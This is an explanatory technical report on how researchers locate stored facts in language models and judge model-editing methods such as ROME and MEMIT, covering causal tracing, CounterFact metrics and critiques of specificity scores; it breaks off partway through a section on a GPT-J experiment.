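# Testing localization and model editing methods on models with known edits

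## Why claims about where a model stores a fact need an independent check

Localization methods are procedures for finding the parts of a neural network responsible for a given output, such as the layers or neurons behind a language model's answer to a factual question. A common example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". The model stores what it learned in training as numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than as text. GPT-2 XL, one of the models in that study, has about 1.5 billion of them. A localization method picks out some of these numbers, or some of the intermediate results the model computes with them, as the ones that matter for "Seattle".

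Researchers want to know where a model stores a fact partly out of scientific interest and partly because model editing and unlearning often start from a claim about location. Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a chosen question while the rest of its behavior stays the same. Unlearning changes a model so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen information, such as a private person's phone number. *LACUNA* (2026), a study by Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues on removing personal data, describes a "localize-first, unlearn-second" approach among the leading unlearning methods. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) lists, among the intuitions behind the field, the idea that how hard knowledge is to unlearn depends on where it is stored. An unlearning method that changes the wrong weights may suppress the answer but leave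 the information in the model, where a later attack can recover it.

Nobody can look at an ordinary trained model and see where it stores a fact. Training adjusts huge numbers of weights in small steps, over billions of words, and leaves no record of which steps taught the model about the Space Needle. Researchers have therefore built testbeds, which are models where they know a fact's location because they chose it or recorded the change they made.

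### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward module, also called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both modules add their results to each position's running vector, so later layers receive the sum of everything earlier layers contributed.

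The feed-forward layer works in two steps:

h = σ(Wx)
o = Vh

Here x is the incoming vector, W and V are weight matrices, and σ is a simple non-linear function; a common choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. The vector h holds the activations, and o is what the layer adds to the running vector. Multiplying V by h amounts to adding up the columns of V, each scaled by one activation:

o = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

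A neuron is one entry of h together with the column it scales. Row i of W determines which inputs make neuron i active, and the weight vector vᵢ determines what the neuron adds to the output.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a memory, with the rows of W as keys and the columns of V as values. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students read these texts and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows, and one in the sixth layer to military text ending in "base" or "bases". The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's weight vector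 favored most matched the next word of its top training example in up to 3.5% of cases. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so the link is real, but it appeared in only a small minority of neurons and was close to absent in the lower layers.

The same experiments give little support to the idea that each neuron stores one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of the examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. The key-value reading has persisted nonetheless, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it with the same formula.

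### Changing one answer with a rank-one update

Meng and colleagues built their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on a variant of this idea. They treat the matrix V as a linear associative memory, in which a key is a whole pattern of activations k and the stored value is the output Vk. To change one fact is then to change the output for one pattern. The simplest way to do so is a rank-one update:

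V′ = V + ukᵀ

(Textbooks usually write uvᵀ, but this report uses k to avoid a clash with the neurons' weight vectors.) For any activation vector h, the new output is V′h = Vh + u(kᵀh). The term kᵀh is a single number that measures the overlap between h and k, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the overlap is zero, the vectors are orthogonal and the update has no effect on that input.

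For example, suppose a toy layer has three neurons with weight vectors v₁ = (2, 0), v₂ = (1, 1) and v₃ = (2, 1), and its output has two entries, a score for "Seattle" and a score for "Paris". If the Space Needle produces the activations (1, 1, 0), the output is v₁ + v₂ = (3, 1), and the answer is "Seattle". Now update V with k = (1, 1, 0) and u = (−1, 1). The Space Needle's overlap with k is 2, so its output shifts by 2u = (−2, 2) to (1, 3), and the answer becomes "Paris". A second landmark, with activations (0, 0, 1), has no overlap with k and keeps its answer. A third, with activations (0, 1, 1), shares neuron 2 with the Space Needle. Its overlap with k is 1, so its output moves from (3, 2) to (2, 3), and its answer also changes from "Seattle" to "Paris".

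Such accidents are the normal case. ReLU activations are never negative, so two patterns are orthogonal only when they have no active neuron in common, and with a tenth or more of all neurons active that will hardly ever happen. ROME therefore uses a corrected direction in place of k:

V′ = V + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Vk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here k\* is the pattern for the subject, v\* is the wanted output, and C = KKᵀ is a matrix that records which activations tend to occur together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The formula makes k\* produce exactly v\* while keeping the total squared error on the other stored pairs as small as possible. If C is computed from the three toy patterns, C⁻¹k\* is (1, 0, 0) and Λ is (−2, 2). The update then changes only v₁, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the third landmark stays in Seattle.

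| Subject | Activations | Before the edit | Plain update | ROME's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 1, 0) | (3, 1) Seattle | (1, 3) Paris | (1, 3) Paris |
| Second landmark | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 1) Seattle | (2, 1) Seattle | (2, 1) Seattle |
| Third landmark | (0, 1, 1) | (3, 2) Seattle | (2, 3) Paris | (3, 2) Seattle |

In a real model, Meng and colleagues obtain k\* by feeding the model short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. To find v\*, they search for the layer output that makes the new answer most probable, with a penalty if the model's general description of the subject drifts. They change the weights only after this, in one step. A successor, MEMIT, writes many facts at once by spreading a calculated change over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026)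 still uses MEMIT as the representative locate-then-edit method.

### Where the information is, which weights hold it, and where to intervene

The question "where is the fact?" can mean at least three things, and much of the literature slides between them.

"Where a model stores a fact" can mean three things. It can mean which internal states contain the information while the model computes its answer. Causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores one internal state at a time, bears on this question. It can also mean which weights hold the information when the model is idle, so that the information would be missing if those weights had never learned it. For engineering purposes, it can mean where a change to the model works best.

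The layer that stores a fact can differ from the layers where restoring a state recovers the answer and from the layers where an edit changes it. Suppose that the feed-forward layer in layer 6 adds "Seattle" to the running vector when the model reads the word "Needle". Every later state at that position also carries "Seattle", since later layers add to the vector and seldom remove anything from it. Restoring the state after layer 9 may well bring back the right answer, although the weights of layers 7 to 9 hold nothing about the Space Needle. An edit in layer 12 could subtract "Seattle" and add "Paris" whenever the Space Needle's pattern arrives, which would override the stored fact without changing the weights that hold it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general hypothesis of this kind: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that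 some do."

The difference matters most for unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the stage at which a model looks up a fact from the later stage at which it extracts the attribute, and hypothesizes that edits to the lookup stage last better. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the knowledge is still in the model's internal states, and an adversary may find another way to get it out. Two edits could therefore do equally well on the original question even if only one of them removed the knowledge.

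### The locality hypothesis and the usual argument for it

Searching for the weights that hold a fact assumes the locality hypothesis, which says that a small, identifiable set of parameters holds a single fact. Meng and colleagues adopt a version of it. They place factual associations in the middle feed-forward layers, at the point when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) locates facts in individual neurons. Its method raises a neuron's activation step by step from zero to its normal value, adds up the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and keeps the neurons with the highest totals, typically two to five per fact.

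*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells", neurons selective for one person, place or thing. Suppressing them makes a model lose its facts about that entity, and activating a single one is often enough for the model to recall them. The effect is clearest for popular entities and in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper calls it common but not universal. The paper also calls these neurons access points, since a neuron that gives access to facts about an entity need not store any of them.

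Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, doubt that the neurons hold knowledge at all. They applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar and traced whether an English determiner is singular ("this", "that") or plural ("these", "those") to two neurons in the model BERT. They think feed-forward layers hold patterns of word use, some of which happen to look like facts. Even if they are wrong about this, a short list of neurons is not evidence that the method has found a fact, because it returns one as readily for a rule of grammar as for a capital city.

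Researchers have therefore leaned on a further kind of evidence, the successful edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the pattern as a template that many interpretability studies share: a heuristic proposes a place, the researcher alters the model's internal representations there, and if the behavior changes as expected, the change counts as support for the place. Applied to weights and spelled out, the argument runs:

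1. A localization method picks out a place L for fact F.
2. An edit confined to L changes the model's answer about F and leaves most other answers alone.
3. An edit confined to L would do this only if the weights at L held F.
4. So the weights at L hold F.

Experiments can establish the first two premises. The third usually goes unstated, and the conclusion depends on it entirely. The toy layer above already breaks it. ROME's form of the update moved the Space Needle to Paris by changing v₁ alone. Adding (−2, 2) to v₂ instead would produce exactly the same output for the Space Needle, (1, 3), with v₁ untouched. Before either edit, "Seattle" got two points from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2. Someone who had tried only the edit to neuron 2 would have seen it succeed and might have concluded that neuron 2 stored the fact. (The change to v₂ does more damage elsewhere, since it sends the third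 landmark to Paris too, but that is a fact about which other subjects use neuron 2.)

Meng and colleagues tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which causal tracing had also identified, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. This is better evidence than a single successful edit, but it compares averages over many facts, and those can match even if causal tracing is no guide to where any individual fact is stored. Their interpretation is also in some tension with a conjecture in the same paper, that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in layer 17 is very little evidence about whether the original fact was in layer 17 or layer 14.

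Hase and colleagues point out more generally that a successful edit at the suggested place does not by itself show that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, that this place is necessary for the change, or that it is the best place to edit. Above all, it does not show whether the same change would have worked somewhere else.

A defender of the argument can answer that the edits are very small. Success is easy if a researcher may alter half the model, but when a rank-one change to one matrix also carries over to rewordings of the question, its success seems unlikely to be luck. Wang and Veitch take this reply seriously, and it does make it plausible that the chosen place can control the answer. But only edits at other places of the same size can show how many of them could control it too.

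### Why a second attribution method does not help

Comparing two localization methods on the same fact does not show whether either is correct. Boglioni and colleagues object that this check is circular, because scoring one method against the locations proposed by another measures only how far the two agree.

Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they usually draw on the same activations, gradients and prompts and so can make the same mistake. For example, suppose a neuron becomes strongly active before any city name. A method that ranks neurons by activation will rank it highly for the Space Needle, as will a method that ranks them by their effect on the probability of "Seattle". Both results will suggest that the neuron stores a fact about the Space Needle, when it only signals that a city comes next. Wang and Veitch raise a related concern about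 edits. In the experiment they replicate, the choice of location and the design of the edit both rely on statistics of the same activations, so a location that scores well in the search will tend to respond well to the edit for that reason alone.

Disagreement between methods is no more informative than agreement. Niu and colleagues point out that the knowledge-neuron work places facts in the upper layers, while Meng and colleagues place them in the middle layers. One of the two may be wrong. Both may be right, since the first studied BERT and the second studied GPT models, which differ in design. Or they may have measured different things under the same name. We could not use a third attribution method to settle the question, because its accuracy would be just as uncertain.

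### What can serve as a reference

Researchers can settle a claim about where a model stores a fact by comparing it with a ground-truth location, one that the builder of the testbed fixes without using any localization method. One way to get such a location is to plant the information. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, teach a model a new sentence by training only a small set of preselected weights, and Boglioni and colleagues do something similar with the personal data of invented people. Another way is to apply a known edit, such as ROME's, to a trained model, record which matrix it changed, and test whether a localization method can find the change from the edited model. A third is to build a small network around a known algorithm, so that the role of each component in its circuit is known before anyone analyzes it.

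None of these is available for a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, so researchers use substitutes. In a deletion test, Chang and colleagues switch off the neurons a method identifies and check whether the model loses the target text while keeping other memorized texts. A consistency test, such as the one in *Knowledge Localization* (2024), checks whether a method identifies the same neurons when the question is reworded. A method can pass either test and still be wrong about where the fact is stored. Switching off a neuron that only relays a fact will also remove the fact from the output, and a method with a fixed bias toward certain neurons will return them for every wording.

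## How an edit is scored: efficacy, generalization and specificity

Papers usually call an edit successful when the edited model scores well on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy measures how well the edit produces the intended output on the prompt used to make the edit. Generalization measures how well the new answer holds up when that prompt is reworded. Specificity measures how well the edit leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. Many papers call specificity "locality", but the term doesn't refer to a location in the network. Any argument that a successful edit shows where information is stored depends on how these scores are defined.

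### What a CounterFact record contains

Many of the published numbers come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues released with ROME. Each record specifies an edit that should make the model give a false answer. They chose false answers because in earlier benchmarks the model often gave the new answer a high probability even before the edit, which inflated the editing methods' scores. A false answer usually starts with a low probability, so a high probability afterwards must come from the edit.

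One record concerns the French actress Danielle Darrieux:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject, s | Danielle Darrieux |
| Relation, r | has as mother tongue |
| True object | French |
| False target, t | English |
| Edited prompt | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" |
| Paraphrases, two per record | such as "Danielle Darrieux is a native speaker of" |
| Neighborhood prompts, ten per record | such as "The native language of Montesquieu is" |

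A neighbor is another subject that has the same true object for the same relation. Montesquieu's native language was French too, so the edit should not change the model's answer about him. Meng and colleagues test neighbors because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. An older dataset, zsRE, checks specificity with one unrelated fact from a very large pool. All editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on that check, and unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%. The five editors that Meng and colleagues ran on both datasets scored between 30.9% and 75.4% on CounterFact's neighbors.

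In the original scoring, efficacy is the share of records for which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the false target (such as "English") than to the true object (such as "French"). Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases. Specificity is the share of neighborhood prompts for which the true object stays more probable than the false target. Meng and colleagues combine the three with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one is low. Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, brought GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to 100% efficacy and 96.6% generalization, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. The ordinary average of these three scores is 69, which would obscure the loss of specificity, while the harmonic mean is 25.5. ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9% on the same model, for a harmonic mean of 91.5.

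### One edit worked through

Counting ignores how far apart the probabilities are, so a false target with probability 0.51 against 0.49 for the true target counts as much as one with 0.99 against 0.01. Hase and colleagues therefore use normalized scores, where 1 is the best possible result. Let p be a probability before the edit, p′ the same probability after the edit, r\* a rewording of the relation, and s\* a neighboring subject.

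Rewrite score (efficacy) = [p′(t | s, r) − p(t | s, r)] / [1 − p(t | s, r)]

Paraphrase score (generalization) = [p′(t | s, r\*) − p(t | s, r\*)] / [1 − p(t | s, r\*)]

Neighborhood score (specificity) = 1 − |p′(t | s\*, r) − p(t | s\*, r)| / [0.5 + |p(t | s\*, r) − 0.5|]

Efficacy and generalization divide the rise in the target's probability by the largest possible rise. Specificity divides the size of the change in probability, in either direction, by the largest possible change, then subtracts the result from 1. The largest possible change from a starting probability p is the larger of p and 1 − p. For example, a probability of 0.05 can change by at most 0.95, and one of 0.70 by at most 0.70.

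The numbers in this example are invented. The Darrieux edit raises the probability of "English" from 0.02 to 0.93 on the edited prompt, from 0.03 to 0.70 on a paraphrase, and from 0.05 to 0.25 on the Montesquieu prompt.

Rewrite score = (0.93 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.91 / 0.98 ≈ 0.93

Paraphrase score = (0.70 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.67 / 0.97 ≈ 0.69

Neighborhood score = 1 − 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.79

The same edit may look flawless by the original counts. If the probability of "French" for Montesquieu drops from 0.60 to 0.45, it is still higher than the 0.25 for "English", so the neighbor counts as untouched.

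### What each score misses

Efficacy measures whether the edited model produces the target word, not the quality of the rest of its text. After an editor called KE made the edit "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", GPT-2 XL repeated the word "medicine" over and over. A version of KE that Meng and colleagues trained on CounterFact reached 99.9% efficacy, but its fluency score, which is lower for repetitive text, fell from 626.6 to 383.0. The fluency score can also miss differences that readers notice. Fifteen volunteers tended to find ROME's text less fluent than that of a constrained form of fine-tuning, although the two had nearly the same fluency score (621.9 and 621.4).

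CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name. ROME takes its key from that name, so the generalization test never varies the part of the prompt that the edit depends on. The test also never reverses the statement, although Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" needs a separate edit from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". CounterFact doesn't test an edit's consequences either. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister, which should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse.

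The neighborhood score tracks the probability of only one wrong answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "French" for Montesquieu from 0.60 to 0.10, leaves "English" at 0.05, and shifts the other 0.50 to other words. The model has nearly lost the fact, but the neighborhood score is still a perfect 1.00. The original count also records a success, because 0.10 is more than 0.05.

Researchers must also decide what counts as giving an answer, and the choice can change how editors rank. Pohl and colleagues edited GPT-J with batches of 16 facts and scored 2,048 CounterFact examples under three rules. MEMIT came first of four editors, with 0.866, under CounterFact's own rule, which compares the probabilities of the two answers. It came last, with 0.312, when every token of the target had to be the model's top prediction, and third, with 0.462, when the target only had to appear somewhere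 in the generated text. The comparison rule is also lenient, since an unedited GPT-J scores 0.614 on it, against 0.095 under the top-prediction rule. Searching generated text can count a word that doesn't answer the prompt. Given "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one model wrote about the Italian parliament and then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome, and the rule counted "Rome" as the answer.

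### Harder tests of specificity

Specificity has drawn the most criticism. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier et al., 2023) introduced CounterFact+, which makes CounterFact's specificity test harder by putting the edited statement before every neighborhood prompt. An example prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct continuation is still "French".

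An ordinary question about Montesquieu may overlap too little with Darrieux's pattern for a rank-one update to have much effect. The longer prompt contains Darrieux's full name, so the update adds "English" at that position, and attention can carry it to where the model answers about Montesquieu. The test is fair in that respect, because ordinary text often mentions two people in one paragraph. However, a sentence about English might also sway an unedited model, so a fair comparison gives both models the same long prompt.

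The second addition in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* is a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL = Σ p(w) ln [p(w) / p′(w)], summed over all possible next tokens w

The KL divergence is zero if the edit changes nothing and grows with any shift in probability, whichever words become more likely. If we count all words other than "French" and "English" as one, it ranks the two invented cases in the opposite order from the neighborhood score. It is about 0.15 for the edit that raised "English" to 0.25, and about 0.76 for the edit that wiped out "French" but had a perfect neighborhood score. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used the harder prompts and this measure, and found that the editing methods of the time had low specificity.

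Other researchers have looked for side effects with a general exam, usually MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, tested whether MMLU can detect the damage from a single edit. They taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct new facts from longer passages, one passage at a time. For each of 975 edits, they prepared three test items: a Wikipedia passage on a related subject that shared no facts with the edit, a random Wikipedia passage, and a short unrelated fact. They then scored how similar the model's output was before and after the edit, with 100 meaning no difference.

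Accuracy on MMLU was 64.06% before editing, and the largest drop among seven editors was 1.17 percentage points. The paper's text attributes this drop to ROME, but its table lists it under AnyEdit, an editor designed for long texts, and shows a drop of 0.80 points for ROME. On the purpose-built items, the smallest drop was 16.56 points, for AlphaEdit, a successor of MEMIT, and the drop for ROME was 20.40 points.

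These are different units, so the ratio between them does not mean "14 times more damage". An unedited model scores 100 on similarity by definition, because the test compares it with itself, and a harmless rewording lowers the score just as a lost fact does. The ranking of the editors is better evidence against MMLU. In a second dataset of 1,000 edits, AnyEdit had the largest loss on MMLU (1.62 points) and the smallest loss in similarity (13.76 points). A researcher choosing by MMLU would have rejected the editor that, by the similarity measure, changed the model's other answers least.

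General exams do detect damage once it has accumulated. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up to 10,000 CounterFact edits in sequence on the same Llama model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, when edit success and the model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell sharply. Such an exam can detect a ruined model, but it is much too coarse to compare two single edits.

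### Specificity without fixed answers

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to any specificity test that compares the edited model with a fixed correct answer. Specificity concerns what the edit changed, and a fixed answer is a poor record of how the model behaved before the edit.

They took 2,000 specificity questions from zsRE, put them to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had a second model judge the answers. Only about 33% agreed with the dataset, so most of the questions test whether an edit preserved knowledge that the model never had. Even within this third, the output matched the reference string exactly in just 0.5% of cases. ("MIT" fails if the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".)

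A more lenient test shows the model the reference answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. But after "Massachusetts", a model will readily predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The unedited model scored 40.6% on the questions it had answered in agreement with the dataset and 37.6% on the rest. Because these scores are so close, the test is unlikely to detect when an edit destroys a fact the model knew.

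Liu and colleagues then damaged a model by controlled amounts. MEMIT chooses the change Δ to a weight matrix V by minimizing two terms:

Σᵢ ‖(V + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first term measures how far the layer's outputs for the new facts, with keys kᵢ, are from the wanted outputs mᵢ. The second measures how much the change disturbs the outputs for other inputs, with keys kⱼ. The factor λ weights this second term, so a smaller λ permits more disturbance. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits at once, with five values of λ spanning four orders of magnitude. The last two columns of the table show their proposed replacement, top-k overlap. This is the share of the k most probable next tokens that are the same before and after the edit, measured at the end of the question.

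| Setting | Exact match with fixed answer | True answer beats false target | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 1.5 × 10⁶ | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| λ = 1.5 × 10⁴ (usual value) | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| λ = 1.5 × 10² | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 70.8% |

The old scores vary by about two and a half points across the whole experiment, even though at MEMIT's usual setting the edits changed the most probable next token on nearly a quarter of the questions. Every edited model also scores higher on exact match than the unedited one, which makes no sense for a measure of preservation.

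The same disagreement affects comparisons between methods. Liu and colleagues ran ten editors on zsRE, and AdaEdit had the highest specificity by both fixed-answer scores, well above the unedited model. Its top-1 overlap was only 13.8%, against 46.0% for MEMIT. This may be because thousands of short question-and-answer edits teach a model to reply in the dataset's terse style, which would raise its match with the reference strings while changing nearly everything it outputs. Liu and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the editors in the same order on zsRE and CounterFact, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation averaged 0.10 for the fixed-answer scores and 0.82 for the new ones.

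This is a convincing case against fixed answers, but a weaker one for top-k overlap. The test of the new score is how closely it follows the disturbance term ‖Δkⱼ‖. Both measure distance from the original model, so they should agree to some extent even if neither is a good guide to lost knowledge. Overlap also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A model that begins its answer with "Hugo" instead of "The" loses top-1 overlap even if it names the same actor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only one position and misses valid alternative continuations. No specificity score means much alone. WISE had the best top-1 overlap on CounterFact, at 97.7%, but its efficacy was 18.0%, so it preserved the model mainly by hardly editing it.

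### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

Much the same group had already criticized the efficacy score in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that an edit may only link a name to a word, without changing what the model treats as true. Standard tests can't detect this because the target is always the right answer, so the group added prompts for which the target is wrong.

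The design has four conditions. They edit the model with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or "... is not English", and then prompt it with either "is" or "is not". "English" is the right output only if edit and prompt agree. They tested nine editors on two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and counted only exact matches. These are MEMIT's results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the percentage of cases in which the model produced the edit target:

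| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The values in the second and fourth columns should be near zero. The methods clearly fail on three of the four datasets, but Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four is too strong for Wiki-Counterfact. On that dataset, no editor produced the target on more than 8.2% of negated prompts after an ordinary edit to this model.

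Language models may handle "not" badly even without editing, and this may account for some of the 69.4% in the second column. The paper gives no results for an unedited model on the negated prompts, so we can't tell how much. The fourth column is harder to explain this way, because its prompt is an ordinary positive one, for which an unedited model would seldom answer "English". The edit specified only that English is *not* the language, yet the edited model answered "English" in 81.5% of cases.

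This may be because a transformer's state at one word cannot depend on later words. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", ROME and its successors act at "Darrieux", which comes before "is not". The edit therefore adds the same push toward "English" with or without the negation, and later layers would have to undo it when the negation is present.

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On CounterFact, MEMIT had 98.2% efficacy with Llama but only 64.6% accuracy on these questions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it had 93.4% efficacy and 37.3% accuracy. Their way of counting somewhat exaggerates the gap, because they left out every statement that the model had called true both before and after the edit. Even so, an edit that had replaced the fact should have scored higher than 37.3%.

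### What no output score can show about location

Every score described so far, old or new, is computed only from the model's outputs. The formulas contain p and p′ but no term for the changed weights, so an edit at another layer that overrides the stored fact can reach 1.00 on all three normalized scores, just like an edit that rewrites the fact where it is stored. In GPT-J, ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at its default layer, layer 6, and above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tried except the last.

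One of the editors that Pohl and colleagues compared changes no weights. It puts the new facts in front of the prompt as ordinary sentences. On CounterFact with GPT-J, it scored 0.794 by the comparison rule, not far behind MEMIT's 0.866, and it beat MEMIT under both of the other rules. Its score can't be evidence about an edited location, because it edits no part of the network.

A low efficacy score doesn't show where a fact is stored either. Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL at the neurons that the knowledge-neuron method selected, and efficacy was 28.7%, barely above the unedited model's 22.2%. Those neurons may not hold the facts, or they may hold them but adding a scaled word vector to their weights is a poor way to write a new one. Distinguishing these explanations requires a testbed with planted facts and a score such as Recall@k%, the share of planted neurons that a method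 ranks in its top k%.

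## Causal tracing compared with edit success in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues chose which layer ROME edits by using causal tracing, which gives each layer a score for each fact. If edits work because they change the place where a fact is stored, they should work better at layers with high scores for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this in GPT-J, one fact at a time, and found almost no relation between a layer's score and edit success there.

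### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and answers "Seattle". The researcher records the internal states at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
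3. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the state with its recorded clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the probability that this one state brings back:

Tracing effect = p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)

Here o is the true answer, s_noise the noisy subject, r the relation, and v the clean state at the chosen token and layer. Hase and colleagues plot an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.40 (an invented number), the tracing effect would be 0.40 − 0.001 = 0.399.

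A fact with a clean probability of only 0.30 could never reach that value, however well the restoration worked. To compare facts, Hase and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the noise removed:

Fractional tracing effect = [p(o | s_noise, r, v) − p(o | s_noise, r)] / [p(o | s, r) − p(o | s_noise, r)]

In the example this is 0.399 / 0.922, or about 0.43. A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it recovered the full probability.

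In practice, researchers restore a window of neighboring layers because restoring the output of a single feed-forward layer is usually not enough to recover the answer. Hase and colleagues restore five feed-forward outputs at a time, so their value for layer 6 measures the combined effect of layers 4 to 8, not the effect of layer 6 alone. For each fact and layer, they keep only the largest value across all tokens.

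### How ROME and MEMIT chose their layers

Meng and colleagues averaged causal traces over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from those states.

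They then repeated the restoration while holding the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. Restoring a clean early state seems to bring back the answer only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it. This is fairly good evidence that those layers take part in recalling facts.

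ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on the averaged traces. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, applied the same test but selected the whole range of critical feed-forward layers instead of a single one. Hase and colleagues give that range as layers 4 to 9, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives it as 3 to 8. These are presumably the same six layers, with the first count starting at 1 and the second at 0. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the averaged traces on a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, and edited layers 3 to 10, where the effects of fixing the feed-forward and the attention outputs differ most. It also compared eight candidate ranges by their editing scores.

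### 652 facts at nine layers

An average trace picks out the same layer for every fact. To test whether an individual fact's trace indicates which layer to edit, Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the facts for which the true answer appeared in the first 36 tokens of GPT-J's continuation. This left 652 facts, about a third of the sample. For many of them, the trace was strongest outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

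They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. (An appendix lists layer 24 instead of 25.) For each fact and layer, they had a fractional tracing effect and a rewrite score, which measures how much the edit raised the probability of the false answer.

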